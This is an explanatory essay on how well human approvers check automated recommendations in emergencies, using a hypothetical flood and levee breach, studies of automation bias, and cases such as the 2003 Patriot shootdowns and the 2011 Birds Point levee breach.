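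Such a check still has some value. An approver who depends on the software for every fact can notice that its reasons don't support its advice, object to the way it ranks the sites, or refuse to flood 30 homes to save warehouses. She may also happen to know something the software didn't tell her, such as having seen workers raising the levee, but a city shouldn't rely on that chance.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that software that copies the existing procedure will make the same errors faster. He cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. For a city, this means comparing the software's predictions with the actual waterline after every flood, including small ones. But nobody can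 undo a mistaken breach, so the city also has to know beforehand which facts its approver cannot check.

It can find out in a few hours, in dry weather, by doing the following for each approver:

1. List the facts that would change her decision if they were wrong.
2. Trace each fact back to an observation. "The database" is not an observation. A gauge reading, a dated photograph or a person who went and looked is.
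3. Do the same for the software, and mark every fact for which she and the software depend on the same observation.
4. Ask who else might know that the fact has changed, and where that person would write it down. Find out whether the software, or anyone in the control room, reads what is written there.
5. Write down who chose the options, the ranking rule, the cutoffs, the details on the screen and the default, and when the city last approved them.
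6. For each marked fact, name a person or an instrument that could contradict the software. If there is none, put on record that her approval does not check that fact.

For the official who would order the breach, the result might look like this:

| Fact | Software's source | Approver's source | Could she catch a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the city's levee | 2019 survey in the city database | The red line on the software's chart | No, the public works files are in another system |
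| Present level of the river | Automatic gauge | The same gauge, and a camera on the bridge | Yes, if someone looks at the camera |
| People on the farmland | Property register | A map made from the register | No, seasonal workers are missing from both |
| How far a breach would lower the river | Vendor's river model | A summary of the model's results | No, unless an engineer has a separate estimate |
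| Whether the digging crew is ready | Status message from the crew | Radio call to the foreman | Yes |

The official in this example can check the river and the crew, and she would probably feel well informed. But she has no way to discover that the levee is half a meter higher than the software assumes, or that workers are sleeping in a barn on the farmland. A public works engineer could correct the levee height in a two-minute phone call, and a sheriff's deputy could find the workers by driving the farm roads. The city has to arrange both checks before the river rises, because nothing on her screen would prompt her to ask for them.

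## Estimating how often people follow wrong advice

An official about to order the levee breach can check the river on the bridge camera, but she may not look, or she may look and still believe the software. How much her approval protects anyone depends on the share of the software's wrong recommendations that she catches and the share of its correct ones that she rejects. In studies, people have followed a machine's wrong advice anywhere from less than a tenth of the time to every time. Much of the difference comes from how good a chance participants had of recognizing that the advice was wrong.

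### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the software missed

Automation bias takes two forms, which psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. An approver makes an error of commission if she follows the software's list and sends police to a house that will stay dry. If the software leaves out a cottage where an old man sleeps at ground level, she may make an error of omission by never considering it.

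Omissions can be very common. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students watching the same gauges without an aid. An approver reviewing 400 addresses has a harder task than either group, because the addresses the software missed aren't in front of her. Someone has to look for them separately, for instance in the city's register of people who need help to leave.

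Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. The earlier research they summarize emphasizes two causes of automation bias, mental overload and trust. Overloaded people have little attention to spare for checking advice, and they are more likely to skip a check when it is harder. People who trust the system see no reason to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a low-stakes experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer.

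Reliable software can make this worse. An earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 19 of every 20 addresses belong on the list, an approver who investigates one will nearly always find that the software was right, so she learns that investigating is a waste of time. People also tend to miss rare things, whether or not a machine is involved. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

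Better software may still be worth having even if the approver catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the vendor cuts the number of wrong entries from 20 to 4, and the approver, who now expects the list to be right, catches 10 percent of them instead of 60. Needless removals fall from 8 to between 3 and 4. The families are better off on the whole, but the approver now prevents less than one needless removal per flood. The city would have to keep her mainly for other reasons, such as having someone who can answer to the families.

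Working with a biased AI may also change an official's own judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help ended. So an official who has used one flood model for years may repeat its errors even when a network outage forces her to work without it.

People can become reluctant to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a single mistake, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. People seem to forgive their own errors more easily than an algorithm's.

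Algorithm aversion is harder to identify in a real disaster. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output. But the Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while men in the control room reported that it was descending toward them. They were under great stress and may have misread the system's output rather than distrusted it.

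### The West Point experiment

The most relevant recent evidence comes from the US Military Academy at West Point, where Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets in May 2025. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet judged ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each one, and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

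In most rounds a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from an identical survey of the general public in nine countries.

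In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young people in the public sample responded to both about the same way. Neither group followed the algorithm much more than the human analyst.

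These results are encouraging for a city that hopes to train its approvers, but the percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it. The study divides by every easier trial in which an AI gave advice, and by design the advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. A second analysis in the paper includes only trials with wrong advice, and its estimates are roughly twice as high, at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

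The figures for rejecting correct advice are more doubtful. The study counts 229 rejections by cadets in 516 trials, or 44 percent. Only about 258 of those trials can have involved correct advice, so cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, because they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice. Most of them had probably given the right answer before the AI agreed with them, and the study counted keeping that answer as not following the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate people's distrust of the system from confidence in their first answer. A city should not use the 44 percent figure to estimate how often its approver would reject a correct entry.

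Cadets would stop fewer than 91.7 percent of the AI's mistakes, because the 8.3 percent figure counts only cadets who switched to its wrong answer. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then heard the same wrong answer from the AI had no reason to switch, so the study doesn't count that cadet as biased, even though the final answer was wrong. If cadets were as accurate in these trials as in practice, about 23 percent would have started with the wrong answer, and the AI would have persuaded another 8 percent. Roughly three in ten wrong recommendations would then have survived, equivalent to 6 of the 20 wrong entries on the flood list. The public got only 52 percent right in practice, and the same calculation for them gives about two-thirds, or 13 of the 20. These estimates are rough and probably low, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

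The comparison between the groups has other weaknesses. The cadets were students, not officers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey. The public took it in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters because telling aircraft apart doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But the experiment measures people's readiness to believe an AI, which may have changed a good deal in those three years.

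The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI explain the cadets' advantage. Their second analysis gives this little support, because none of knowledge of AI, trust in it, or accuracy in practice predicted who would follow wrong advice. Being a cadet did, but that could reflect training, the kind of person West Point admits, or being invited by the director of a course they were taking.

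The experiment also could not test omissions. When participants received no advice, they gave one answer and moved on, so they had no chance to notice anything the AI had failed to mention.

### Fire alarms and missile strikes

People deferred much more in earlier experiments that came closer to a real emergency. In Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), volunteers who didn't know what the experiment was about, most of them college students, followed a robot to a conference room to read an article and fill in a survey. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher steered the robot, which took some of them into the wrong room first and drove around it in circles. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot, lit up in red, was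 pointing toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost a few minutes before. The researchers then tested more obvious failures with other volunteers, telling some that the robot had broken down and having it direct others toward a dark room blocked by furniture. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for instructions, and 3 left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 people in the additional tests still followed it.

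The 100 percent follow rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the participants had some reason to follow the robot. There was an exit at the back, and they saw smoke in one direction and a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" in the other. As volunteers on a university campus, they may also have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Still, they had direct evidence that the robot was unreliable and followed it anyway. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The researchers think that under time pressure, participants may have come to see the robot as an authority figure.

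*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a decision closer to the one an approver makes. Participants played the operator of an armed drone, and the researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children. They saw eight gray aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

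When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification 58 percent of the time, and the 423 people in the second, online experiment did so 67 percent of the time. They reversed their decisions about whether to fire about as often. In the first experiment, participants were initially right 72 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time after the robot disagreed. Some reversals corrected mistakes, but if people were initially as accurate in the cases where the robot disagreed as in the other cases, those who had been right changed their answer a little over half the time.

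Giving the robot a face and gestures made little difference to how often people changed their answers. In the second experiment, one version only displayed its opinion in a text box during the task, and people still changed their identifications in 65 percent of disagreements. A flood program's recommendation looks much like that text box. People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. Those who kept their identifications had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 49 for those who changed them.

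Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble any real military procedure, was not especially stressful, and involved no soldiers, police officers or emergency workers. By design, participants also could not check the picture again or find out whether the robot had been right before. An approver who has only the software's own map and no record of its past mistakes is in the same position, while one who can telephone a deputy near the house is better off.

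### Whether officials do better

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found less cause for concern in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, including in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants.

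Comparing deference to algorithms with deference to human experts does not measure how often people follow wrong advice. If officials defer to both equally often, they show no special deference to machines, but they will still approve wrong lists. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 62 American cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives, and the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths. About 48 percent changed their answer, whether their adviser was a robot or a human. Nearly all of those changed it again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The choice had no right answer to score, and because every cadet received advice, it is hard to say how many would have changed their minds anyway. But the study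 suggests that replacing the software with a human planner would not by itself make an approver more independent, even on the moral question of whose land to flood.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find another bias in their second experiment, where people were more likely to follow a low rating when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made them careful, since Dutch tax officials, partly guided by an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. An approver with a similar bias might question the listing of a house on her own street but accept without thinking the listing of one in a neighborhood she considers troublesome, and her overall rate of catching errors would not reveal the difference.

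Experts doing their own work may generally be more resistant to wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to them, and the few studies that found bias among experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. An emergency manager has a far stronger reason to be careful than a paid online worker. However, few emergency managers have ever had to decide on a levee breach, so it is doubtful that they count as experts when it matters most.

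### Advice from language models

Newer studies use language models, whose advice comes in fluent prose. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read a model's analysis and answered again. Their average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. Some said they deferred to the analysis because it seemed reliable or expert.

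An average gain like this can conceal a lot of harm. Accuracy rises by 12 points if the advice corrects 12 answers in every 100 and spoils none, but also if it corrects 30 and makes 18 correct ones wrong. These results are equally good on a quiz but not in decisions about forced removals, where each spoiled answer may be a family whom the approver would have left alone without the software's advice. The study counts both kinds of change separately, as every test of an approver should.

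*Confirmation bias* (2025) measured how likely people thought a model's guess was to be right before and after they interacted with the model. They moved toward the guess whether it was right or wrong, but less when it was wrong, so they were not following blindly. When the model was wrong, people who saw its arguments were more accurate than people who saw only its guess, apparently because they could find fault with the arguments. Romeo and Conti are less hopeful about explanations, which in their review often made a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate.

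### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known field case comes from the invasion of Iraq, in which American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is an air defense system that tracks and classifies flying objects, and it can fire automatically or wait for its crew to decide. On March 23, 2003, a battery's software classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

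A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. The task force noted that this design made sense against heavy missile attacks. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, put much of the blame on uncritical trust in the automation, among commanders as well as crews.

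The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found other causes too. The software's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of who was in the air. Their training had covered typical threats but not how to recognize a false alarm.

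This crew had hardly any good evidence that the software was wrong, and they believed the missile was coming at them. A more skeptical crew with the same equipment might also have fired, so the case supports giving approvers a second source of information at least as much as it supports warning them about automation bias.

The Navy pilot's death is harder to attribute to anyone's decision. By Paul Scharre's later account, a command post ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and Patriot fired as soon as they were ready. The people in charge had meant only to prepare to fire. But Patriot was also credited with stopping probably all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged, and a crew that distrusted it might have let one through. A city faces the same trade-off each time its approver rejects an address.

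### The arithmetic for the flood

With 20 wrong entries among the 400, as before, even a fairly good approver can leave more people in danger than the software would alone. How much she helps or harms depends on both of her rates:

| Approver | Wrong entries caught | Correct entries rejected | Needless removals | Endangered households struck off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
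| Trusting | 10% | 1% | 18 | About 4 |
| Suspicious | 60% | 10% | 8 | 38 |
| Discerning | 60% | 1% | 8 | About 4 |

The suspicious approver looks conscientious but may do the most harm. She prevents 12 needless removals and puts 38 households at risk. Her review improves on the unreviewed list only if a needless removal is more than three times as bad as leaving a household in danger, and few people would say that it is.

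More generally, let *c* be the share of wrong entries she catches, *r* the share of correct entries she rejects, and *k* how many times worse it is to leave an endangered household in place than to remove a safe one. Her review reduces total harm only if 20*c* is greater than 380*rk*, which means *r* must be less than *c*/(19*k*). If *c* is 60 percent and both mistakes are equally bad, she can reject at most about 3 percent of the correct entries. If leaving a household in danger is ten times as bad, the limit is about 0.3 percent, or one household on the list.

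Hardly anybody could meet that standard by reading a screen. But rejected households can still take the bus, and the approver has options besides accepting or rejecting. If the suspicious approver has time to send an officer to check the 50 addresses she doubts, and the officer sorts them correctly, the city avoids 12 needless removals and leaves nobody off the list. Her suspicion then takes up officers' time but causes no deaths.

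The upstream levee poses a similar problem in a single decision. Suppose that a breach causes $40 million in losses and a flooded city $200 million, as before, and that one in ten of the software's recommendations to breach is wrong. An approver who catches 60 percent of the wrong recommendations saves $2.4 million on average. If she also rejects 10 percent of the correct ones, she loses $14.4 million on average. If she rejects only 1 percent, she loses about $1.4 million, so her review saves about $1 million overall. These figures cover only property and leave out the farmers' claim to have a person decide, but they suggest that a city should worry as much about approvers who say no for poor reasons as about those who always say yes.

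None of the experiments supplies values of *c* and *r* that a city can adopt, so it has to measure them with its own approvers by placing deliberately wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, in a drill. Even a well-measured average can mislead when errors share a cause. If the 20 wrong entries have 20 separate causes, an approver who catches 60 percent of errors will usually leave about 8 on the list. If one outdated survey put all 20 houses there, she will probably either notice that the survey is outdated and remove them all, or miss it and send the police to all 20.

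## Finding time for a human decision, and what to do without it

An approver who catches 60 percent of the software's mistakes with three minutes per household may catch far fewer with half a minute. A city therefore can't judge how well its approvers will catch mistakes until it knows how much time they will have for each household.

### Computing the time budget

The *time budget* is the time left for a human decision after subtracting the time to prepare the act and the time for it to take effect. In the flood case, the river will overtop the city's levee in 10 hours. Engineers need 3 hours to prepare the upstream breach, and the breach needs 2 hours to lower the river at the city, so the official has 5 hours to decide. If she gives the order after 7 hours, the farmers lose their land and parts of the city flood anyway.

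In practice she may have much less time. If the river could arrive two hours earlier than forecast, and the engineers want an hour in reserve in case an excavator breaks down, she has two hours. If she is also asleep when the recommendation arrives and needs 40 minutes to reach the control room, she has an hour and 20 minutes.

She can get some of this time back by ordering the preparation and the breach separately. The engineers can bring the excavators back from the levee if she decides against the breach, so she can order the preparation at once and wait to order the breach until two hours before the river arrives. This gives her 8 hours for the irreversible decision instead of 5. It works only for preparation that the engineers can undo. If they spend the last hour of preparation cutting into the levee and weakening it, she has to decide an hour sooner.

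The time available for review also depends on how long the removals take. Suppose rainwater will close the low streets in 8 hours, two hours before the river overtops, and the police have 50 teams that each need half an hour per household. The teams can visit 100 households an hour, so 400 households take 4 hours, which leaves 4 hours for review. At 3 minutes a household, the review takes 20 hours of work. Five reviewers could finish in time, while a single reviewer would have 36 seconds for each household.

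| Act | Until the river overtops | Preparing or carrying it out | Time it must finish before then | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, with a single order | 10 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Breach, with the preparation already done | 10 hours | None | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Removing 400 households | 10 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Removing one household | 10 hours | Half an hour | 2 hours | 7.5 hours |

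The reviewers and the police can also work at the same time. Five reviewers can get through 100 households an hour, which is as fast as the teams can visit them, so the whole operation could take little more than 4 hours instead of 8. The city could use the time saved to wait for a better forecast before forcing anyone out, or to spend longer on doubtful cases. A single reviewer who takes 3 minutes a household would keep only 10 of the 50 teams busy.

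Five reviewers help only if the law lets the official share her power with them. If it doesn't, the other four can prepare the cases, but she still has to decide all 400 in 4 hours. The city should settle this in its emergency ordinance. It should also time its own approvers, because 3 minutes per case is an assumption, and a household with a disabled resident may need 15.

### Experiments with a clock

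Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate this share for 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, the experts worked against a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 percent as the true share, because a common genetic test requires that level.

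In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the line. Half of these errors came with the countdown and half without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent, but it did seem to make them larger. These estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. But each group had only 19 errors, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. The 7 percent also understates how persuasive wrong advice was because, as in the West Point study, the 560 estimates include cases in which the AI was right.

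With the AI's help, the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average. But when they crossed the 25 percent line to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. This result matters more for an approver, who also has to draw a line when she decides whether to order a removal. A tool that improves her estimates of the water's depth could still lead her to approve more needless removals.

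Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the same 28 experts' answers to estimate how much weight the experts gave to the AI's figure, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so an approver's confidence in the list may be a poor sign that she has checked it.

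Time pressure had a larger effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024). In two online experiments, ordinary people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, and an AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time. In the second experiment, with 316 people, only some participants saw timers. Among those who saw the AI's advice before answering, the share who gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong or second-best rose from 41 percent without timers to 59 percent with them. Timers also reduced the time they spent on a puzzle from 76 seconds to 41.

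That is close to the 36 seconds a single flood reviewer would have. If the same rates applied to the 20 wrong entries on the removal list, reviewers would miss about 8 without time pressure and about 12 with it. Asking people to answer before they saw the advice reduced the rate under time pressure to 44 percent and added 14 seconds per puzzle. For 400 households, that would add about an hour and a half of reviewing, which five reviewers could share.

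Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, with 159 people, did not find a clear increase in following bad advice with timers. The same people worked both with and without timers, and those who had timers first kept up the pace after the timers were removed. If a city plans to have one official rush through the removal list and then think carefully about the levee, that official may rush the levee decision too.

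Software is still worth giving to people in a hurry. In the second experiment, timers reduced accuracy from 66 to 51 percent among people who had no AI, but only from 77 to 74 percent among people who saw the AI's advice first. The software helped most when time was short, though people also followed more of its mistakes then.

None of these participants used force on anyone or faced a family who could argue back. The pathologists knew their work well, while the puzzle solvers were beginners with little at stake. Emergency officials may fall somewhere in between, since few have ordered many forced removals. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a flood. It is more plausible that hurried approvers will also defer more to the software, and that a city will overestimate their judgment if it tests them only in unhurried drills.

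### The Vincennes had the right data

Time pressure can also lead people to make mistakes that the machine did not. In 1988, while the cruiser Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, its crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending toward them. They also told the captain that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter, although it was sending a civilian identification code. The Navy's inquiry found that he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat from the air.

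The crew of the Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's automatic defensive gun was on standby and never fired. On the Vincennes, the large displays the captain watched did not show altitude, so he depended on what his men called out.

Human judgment made the outcome worse here, because the men replaced correct readings with wrong ones. Nobody had asked the computer whether to fire, so this doesn't show that it should have decided alone. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate outside the gun battle, judged the same plane to be no threat. This suggests giving the official in a busy control room a second opinion from somebody outside it who can see the gauge readings directly. A city should not assume that adding a person makes a decision safer if that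 person is frightened and hears the data secondhand.

### Birds Point in stages

The 2011 breach at Birds Point, Missouri, shows how an official can divide an irreversible act into separate orders. The farmland behind the levee is a floodway, land that the government may flood deliberately to lower a river. According to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the government had bought permanent rights to flood most of it. Engineers had buried pipes in the levee for crews to fill with liquid explosive. Under the operations plan, crews were to have everything ready before the river reached 60 feet on the gauge at Cairo, Illinois, and the breach was due at 61 feet.

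Only Major General Michael Walsh, the president of the Mississippi River Commission, could order the breach. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Divine Providence*, the commission historian's account, he approached it in steps:

| Time | What Walsh ordered | What others advised | Cairo gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28 | Keep the explosives barges at Hickman, Kentucky | His district commander agreed, but the general running the reservoirs upstream wanted the pipes loaded | 58.7 feet |
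| April 30, 10:30 a.m. | Move the barges three hours closer | Position them at the levee | About 59 feet |
| May 1, 10 a.m. | Move the barges to the levee | Load the pipes | Above 59.5 feet |
| May 1, after 3 p.m. | Load the pipes | Load the pipes | 59.9 feet |
| May 2, evening | Blow the levee | Blow the levee | 61.7 feet |

While Walsh waited, sheriffs and the National Guard moved all 230 residents out of the floodway. Missouri sued to stop the breach, and a federal judge heard five hours of testimony before refusing. Missouri appealed as far as the Supreme Court and lost. On the morning of April 30, forecasters still expected the river to crest at 60.5 feet, below the level for a breach. If they had been right, the farmers would have kept their crops.

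Loading the pipes with explosive was hard to undo. Someone told Walsh that loading would not commit him to the breach, because crews could pump the explosive out again. But James Lloyd, who knew the procedure best, privately warned him that this would take weeks or even months, and that residents could not go home until the crews had finished. There was also no spare explosive to reload the pipes if the river rose again. Walsh therefore treated loading the pipes almost like the breach and put it off.

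Walsh ordered the loading too late to meet the plan. His staff had estimated on April 28 that preparation would take about 24 hours. The river passed 60 feet on the evening of May 1, so the work should have started on the evening of April 30. Walsh gave the order most of a day later, and then lightning stopped the crews until five the next morning. To save time and explosive, they shortened the breach from 11,000 to 9,000 feet and gave up their backup equipment. The river was already running over the lowest parts of the levee.

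The Corps blew up the levee at 10:03 p.m. on May 2, more than 11 hours after the river had passed 61 feet. Koenig and Holmes (2013), in *Documenting the Stages and Streamflows Associated With the 2011 Activation*, report that the river at Cairo fell more than 0.4 feet in the first hour and nearly a foot in the first six hours. The Corps puts the crop losses at $85 million and the wider economic loss at more than $156 million, not counting damage to buildings and roads.

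People still disagree about whether Walsh waited too long. ProPublica's *How the Army Corps’ Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* argues that his delays caused millions of dollars in avoidable damage around Cairo, a poor and mostly Black city of 2,800 people. The Corps's historian is kinder to him and emphasizes how much the breach saved. Even the Corps's timeline supports the charge that he started loading too late. But he could have ordered the loading on April 30 and still waited for the forecast before the breach, so that charge doesn't imply he should have blown the levee sooner.

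On April 30 Walsh told reporters, "It's not time-phased, it's condition-phased," according to the Southeast Missourian's *Corps general orders barges in position for possible Birds Point levee breach*. A city's plan should give each stage both a condition and a latest time. For example, the excavators might leave as soon as the forecast passes a certain level, while the official must decide on the breach at least two hours before the river could arrive. She should treat any stage she can't undo, such as loading explosive, as a separate decision and allow time for it.

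### When there are only seconds

Some emergencies leave no time for even a short approval. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometers away, flying just above the waves. At 300 meters a second, the missile arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 meters a second, in 28. If the ship needs 10 seconds to aim and 10 more to hit the faster missile, a person has 8 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and decide.

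Navies deal with the lack of time by making the decision earlier. A captain entering dangerous waters can put a defensive gun such as Phalanx into an automatic mode that fires at incoming objects meeting set criteria. The crew can still switch it off. This is much easier to accept than automatic force against people, because a missile has no right to be heard and everyone aboard may die if the gun fires too late. But in 1991 a Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at decoys released by the battleship Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were worse because the software misidentified aircraft with pilots aboard.

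There are similar systems for civil emergencies. Japan's bullet trains brake automatically when sensors detect the first waves of an earthquake. A computer closes the Maeslant barrier, a pair of gates across the shipping channel near Rotterdam, when the forecast water level is high enough, as it did during a storm in December 2023. The gates reopen afterwards, so a mistaken closure mainly delays ships.

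Forced removal is different because it can't happen in seconds. Officers have to drive to the house, and once there they can decide against using force. A city that claims it has to automate removals fully because time is short should have to explain why the officers can't make that decision when they arrive.

### What to do when the budget is too small

The simplest way to handle a long list is to add reviewers, so that each household gets its 3 minutes. A city can borrow reviewers from neighboring counties by video, but many emergency offices have one employee or none, and outside officials may not know the streets or have legal power there. They may also apply different standards, so a family's chance of removal could depend on who opens its file. Extra people help less with a single hard decision, such as whether to flood the farms. Five officials can check five facts about the levee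 at once, but they can't make the decision five times as fast.

A reversible holding action delays the deadline. If sandbags would keep the river out for two more hours, the official has seven hours to decide on the breach instead of five. Parking a bus at the end of a street gives people who are still hesitating more time to change their minds. At Birds Point, the general in charge of the upstream reservoirs held water back while Walsh decided, but later complained that he had no legal authority to hold it for that purpose and that doing so had used up storage he might need. So a holding action may leave less protection for the next day. Some holding actions are also coercive. A police cordon that keeps people in a street while officials decide is a form of detention.

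The city can also let people on the spot decide. Fifty team leaders can judge 50 households at once, and each can see things the approver can't, such as an oxygen machine or a packed suitcase. This is probably the best fallback for removals, provided the law gives the team leaders the power beforehand. But the people who use force would then also authorize it, with nobody else to correct their prejudices or fear. It is a poor fallback for the levee, because the foreman can see the water but not the whole city or all of the farms. President Eisenhower took a far greater risk of the same kind in the 1950s, when he authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. This kept the decision in human hands but gave the elected leader less control over it.

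Letting software act automatically on objects alone is attractive because it requires no judgment about any person. Software can close floodgates, start pumps and stop trains within seconds, and mistakes are usually easy to correct. But it is hard to know that acting on an object will affect nobody. A floodgate that keeps water out of one district, for example, may send it into another. The city should therefore approve machines individually, for specific tasks, after working out who would be affected if each one acted by mistake.

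Pre-authorization lets people make a decision while they have time to think. A council could spend months hearing the farmers, agreeing on compensation and deciding when engineers should breach the upstream levee. It could even build the decision into the levee by lowering one section, so that the river would flood the farms at a chosen height without anyone approving it that night. *Hydraulic modeling of the 2011 New Madrid Floodway activation* (Luke, Kaplan and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes floodways like this, which fill passively as the river rises, from those that people open by a rapid action such as detonation. But a passive floodway would fill even if workers were asleep in a barn, and nobody could call it off. Every pre-authorization has this problem to some degree, because the people who write it cannot foresee everything that might make the act wrong.

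Finally, the city can accept the loss and leave the river alone. This can be reasonable when everyone has left and only property is at risk, because the government avoids deliberately ruining some people to save others on a forecast that nobody has checked. Refusing to act without a decision also gives officials a reason to stay reachable, since they can't blame an automatic rule for what happens. But the families whose houses flood have not agreed to bear that loss for the sake of the farmers' right to a human decision. If people are going to drown, accepting the loss is very hard to defend, and a government with a legal duty to protect life may not be allowed to do it.

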